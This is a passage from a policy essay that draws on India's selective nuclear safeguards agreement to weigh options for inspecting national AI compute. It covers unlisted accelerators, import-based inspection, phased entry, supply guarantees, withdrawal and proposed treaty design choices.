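- **The unlisted 20,000:** 10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days

If a state lists four-fifths of its chips for inspection, the run takes five times as long on the rest, but the state could still finish two such runs a year without an inspector seeing either. The next table varies the share of chips listed and adds a run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties.

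| Share listed | Accelerators left out | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 95% | 5,000 | 58 days | 579 days |
| 99% | 1,000 | 289 days | About 8 years |

The number of accelerators left off the list matters more than the share. A state with a million accelerators could list 99 percent of them and still have 10,000 unlisted, enough to complete the larger run in 289 days. India's government often described its list as a percentage of reactor capacity, and a similar figure for computing could be very misleading.

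The example assumes that the unlisted chips work together efficiently and that the state has the necessary data and engineers, which many states lack. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so the same 20,000 accelerators could produce a more capable model each year.

Satellites could probably find the unlisted site. Its chips are about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and 20,000 H100s draw roughly 20 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. It warns that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". An India-style agreement would have this result even if satellites found every site, because inspectors would have no right to enter the unlisted ones.

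A list of sites on a state's own territory also leaves out computing that the state rents abroad. The US export-control bureau noted when it issued its November chip rule that customers can reach advanced American computing through data centres in other countries (BIS 2026). India's agreement needed no rule about remote access because a state cannot irradiate uranium that way.

### Inspection that follows imported accelerators

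Under India's agreement, any plant that uses imported uranium becomes subject to inspection. This provision carries over to computing better than any other. AI accelerators have serial numbers and do not change form, whereas uranium does at each stage of the fuel cycle. A handful of companies make the accelerators and their essential parts, and only three supply the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used open sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners.

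The United States already runs a programme that resembles India's Annex. BIS describes it as a system of "validated end users", in which the export regulations list approved foreign data centres by name and location, and those centres may then receive chips. The operator accepts security and reporting duties, and its government may have to give assurances. The regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires operators to accept on-site reviews by American officials, and according to Avellar and Grunewald, data centres in the programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Because the inspectors answer to the seller's government, a state with India's history might find them harder to accept than inspectors from an international agency.

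Inspectors would have to check serial numbers and also test that the machines work, because labels can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels.

The Indian rule also covers plutonium made from imported uranium, so a matching AI rule would cover every model trained on imported chips. Inspectors could not enforce it in the same way, because an engineer can copy a trained model to an unlisted computer and leave the original in place. Inspectors who then counted the hardware would find nothing missing.

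A strict import rule would leave most emerging AI states little to select. India could keep eight reactors closed to inspectors because it had its own uranium to run them. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have no domestic supply of accelerators, so if every seller insisted on inspection, nearly all their new computing would come under it, whatever sites they listed. They could choose sites freely only for chips they already owned, made themselves or bought from a seller that didn't require inspection. The rule would therefore depend on Chinese chipmakers as well as American ones requiring inspection, much as the rule for India's uranium imports depends on all sellers asking for safeguards.

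### Phased entry

India opened reactors to inspection in stages between 2009 and 2014, on a timetable it had published in 2006. The timetable made sense because a reactor takes years to build, runs for decades and stays where it is. A list of data centres could be out of date within a year or two, as owners replace their AI chips or move them to another building. A timetable for AI should therefore refer to a state's current stock of chips instead of naming sites.

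A slow schedule would also give the state time to carry out the activity inspectors wanted to monitor. If the illustrative state took two years to open its sites, its full fleet could complete 25 training runs of 10^26 operations each before then. India could also have made more plutonium in reactors it had not yet listed, but plutonium, unlike a trained model, cannot be copied.

States could instead deepen inspections in stages. They could begin by counting chips everywhere, then install power meters and network devices, and check individual jobs once the technology was ready. This order fits the time each technology would take. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install devices outside the chips with perhaps several months of focused work, while new security features inside chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Inspectors could learn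 early whether any large site was missing, which they have never been able to learn in India.

### A guarantee of supply

The IAEA could not guarantee India's fuel, so the promise of supply stayed in the preamble and in agreements with individual suppliers.

An AI inspectorate would be in the same position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls belong to states and groups such as the NSG, not to the IAEA, and that controls on computing would likewise depend on governments. For advanced accelerators, a credible guarantee would have to come mainly from Washington, where the rules change quickly. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that in March 2026 American officials drafted regulations that would have required permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators. They then withdrew the draft, according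 to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. In November the government imposed new licence requirements on chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A buyer that had accepted inspection in order to get chips would have good reason to want a firmer guarantee of supply than language in a preamble.

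A reactor stops when its fuel runs out. Accelerators consume only electricity, so a data centre cut off from new chips would keep working until its existing ones failed, but its owner would fall behind as competitors bought better ones. Stockpiling chips would help less than India's fuel reserve, because chips become obsolete while uranium keeps its value in storage. A cut-off would therefore put little immediate pressure on the buyer, who would still have little protection against its long-term effects.

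A state could ask for guaranteed computing time at an inspected data centre abroad instead of guaranteed chips. Such a promise would be easy to measure in operations per month, but the host could break it in seconds by disconnecting the customer.

### Rules for mixed use

India's agreement can put part of a reactor's new plutonium under safeguards and leave the rest out. An AI model cannot be divided this way, because it works only as a whole. If a developer carried out 20 percent of a training run at a listed site and the rest at an unlisted one, any rule would have to cover the whole model or none of it.

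Accelerators would be easier to substitute than plutonium. If a state moved 1,000 of them from a listed site to a military one, it could replace them with 1,000 of the same type, and inspectors could confirm the swap by checking serial numbers and testing the chips. They would not have to argue, as they might with plutonium, about isotopes or whether the replacement was still in spent fuel.

AI data centres would have a close counterpart to the Indian programme's three overlapping streams, since the same accelerators can serve a hospital and an army on the same day. Inspectors can examine a reactor's spent fuel months later, but computing jobs would leave no waste or residue to show which had run. Inspectors would therefore need records from the whole period or continuous monitoring equipment.

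Imports could also free a state's other chips for military work, even if the imported ones stayed in civilian use. Critics raised the same objection about India's uranium imports. The effect would be small in a state with few chips of its own and large in China, which makes accelerators domestically.

States would probably leave military AI off any list of sites they offered for inspection. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work, partly because states are so secretive about them. Baker and colleagues say small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, but their verification methods are designed for thousands of chips running for months. Members of an agreement might therefore learn very little about each other's weapons, even if they learned a lot about civilian sites.

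### How a state could leave

India cannot remove a working reactor from inspection without the IAEA's consent, at least on the better reading of paragraph 32 of the safeguards agreement. If India broke the agreement, it would still need time to make and separate plutonium, and other governments could use that time to respond.

With AI, they might have less time. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks the time between a decision to break the rules and a dangerous result could conceivably be hours or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous activities may take months. The illustrative fleet needs 29 days for its run. If the agreement copied the NPT's three months' notice, a state that had already locked the inspectors out could complete three such runs before its withdrawal took effect. A model it had trained under inspection would be available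 immediately.

Some proposals would deal with this by letting someone switch the chips off remotely. Four of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such kill switches. India never had to give a foreign government the power to stop a reactor, and it would surely have refused to. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of tools that both verify and enforce. This would reduce the risk of abuse, but a state would still have to trust that the other parties would not all side with its supplier.

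An agreement can also be too hard to leave. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on arms-control history, judges a regime partly by whether a state can refuse or walk away "without losing everything". A right to leave could meet this test if the departing state had to return or shut down the chips it had obtained under the agreement but could keep its other computing.

### What an emerging AI state could offer or withhold

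When India entered the talks in 2005, it had nuclear weapons, a large market and a nuclear programme that outsiders wanted to inspect. The American government also wanted it as a partner against China. Few emerging AI states have a comparable AI programme. If Brazil refused to open its data centres, the leading developers would lose little, and Brazil might lose its supply of chips.

Such states still have things to offer:

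- **Money, power and land.** The Gulf states can pay for very large data centres and supply them with electricity. The American draft of March 2026 would have allowed a single company to install more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country only if its government gave strict security commitments and made "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, according to TrendForce. Few governments outside the Gulf could pay on that scale.
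- **Information about customers.** A host could offer inspection of who uses its data centres. Given Washington's rules on Chinese customers, this may be worth more to it than a count of the chips.
- **A trusted location.** *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can gain influence by mediating and certifying when great powers cannot verify each other's AI. A state acceptable to both Washington and Beijing might host the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.
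- **A market.** India has more users and engineers than the Gulf states, and selling to them matters to American companies.

States can also refuse to sign and host developers who want to avoid inspection. This threat is credible only from states with enough electricity and chips for a large training run, so the Emirates could make it but most African countries could not. A state might also turn to Chinese suppliers, although it would then depend on them instead.

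Timing would matter as much as assets, as it did for India and its suppliers. A buyer of accelerators should secure its guarantees before it accepts inspection, while a supplier should settle inspection terms before it ships the chips. Tom's Hardware's account of the March draft, *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, describes the supplier's approach. The draft would require approval before an export licence and might subject larger installations to American inspections. India could negotiate alone because one great power had decided to change the rules for it. Emerging AI states cannot count on that, so they would probably do better negotiating as a group.

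### Whether partial inspection is better than none

Supporters of self-selection can argue that it brings in states that would reject full inspection. In India's case, the realistic alternative was to leave eight more reactors closed to inspectors. A state that chooses which sites to open can keep its military work private. Its operators learn to keep the necessary records, and inspectors learn which methods work. A government that has seen inspectors protect its secrets at one site may be more willing to open another.

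Coverage can also grow. India listed new reactors of its own design because they needed imported uranium, and a state that kept buying AI accelerators would have a similar incentive to list new data centres. The IAEA's earliest safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an AI agency could expand as gradually. But most of the IAEA's later growth came when states accepted new obligations under the NPT, which weakens the precedent. The eight reactors that India kept out in 2006 are still outside safeguards.

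A state would probably leave out the sites that matter most. It would readily list a data centre that runs a public chatbot, but try to leave out the one where its army or its best developer trained new models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out secret work elsewhere, even under an agreement meant to cover nearly all chips. Self-selection would also make such work legal. Inspectors could truthfully report every year that the listed sites had followed the rules while the state trained a forbidden model at an unlisted site a few kilometres away.

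Self-selected inspection would also reward holdouts. Countries that had opened all their data centres would see another country get the same chips for opening half. They could reasonably ask for the same terms, as Pakistan did after 2008, and some might close sites to inspectors they would otherwise have let in.

Which of these arguments matters more depends on what the agreement is for. If a supplier wants to know that its chips have not gone to a smuggler or a forbidden customer, inspecting the sites that received them is useful even if the rest of the country stays closed. If governments want to keep everyone below a ceiling on capability, the 20,000 unlisted accelerators defeat that purpose, and self-selected inspection could serve only as a first stage, with a date set for the next one.

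### Design choices from the Indian flaws

The Indian record suggests several changes. They are inferences, and no government has proposed them as a package.

| Flaw in the Indian arrangement | Choice for an AI agreement | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors get no account of material in the closed plants | The state declares its total number of accelerators in confidence, and inspectors compare it with makers' sales records | The total may reveal the scale of military computing |
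| India alone decides which plants are civilian | Every site above a fixed size goes on the list unless the state claims a military exception | Operators may split sites to stay below the limit |
| Nothing limits what stays outside | The agreement caps the number of unlisted accelerators | The cap needs lowering as algorithms improve |
| Some plutonium from mixed fuel escapes safeguards | Inspection covers the whole model if listed chips did any of the training | Inspectors must be able to trace the work |
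| The Additional Protocol came after the trade exemption and covers no facility | Suppliers deliver chips in batches, each after the state has granted the agreed access | The buyer bears the risk of delay |
| "Corrective measures" appear in the preamble without a definition | A numbered clause defines a supply failure and its remedy, such as another supplier or compensation | Suppliers dislike binding guarantees |
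| The yearly finding covers only listed items | The yearly report also gives the share of accelerators that inspectors did not see | The state may find the figure embarrassing |

The cap would do the most to fix the problem in the example. If the state could keep only 4,000 accelerators off the list, a run of 10^26 operations on them would take about two years. A limit on the size of each site could not replace the cap, because developers could spread a large training run over many small clusters, as Rahman finds. Rahman also recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

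Drafters would still have to decide who must accept the cap. If only latecomers did, the United States and China could keep hundreds of thousands of unlisted accelerators while Brazil or the Emirates could keep only 4,000, and India's complaint about the NPT would apply almost word for word. If everyone accepted the same cap, those two countries would have to open nearly all their large data centres to inspectors, including some that do military work. They would probably demand a larger exception for themselves, which would give emerging states a reason to demand one too.
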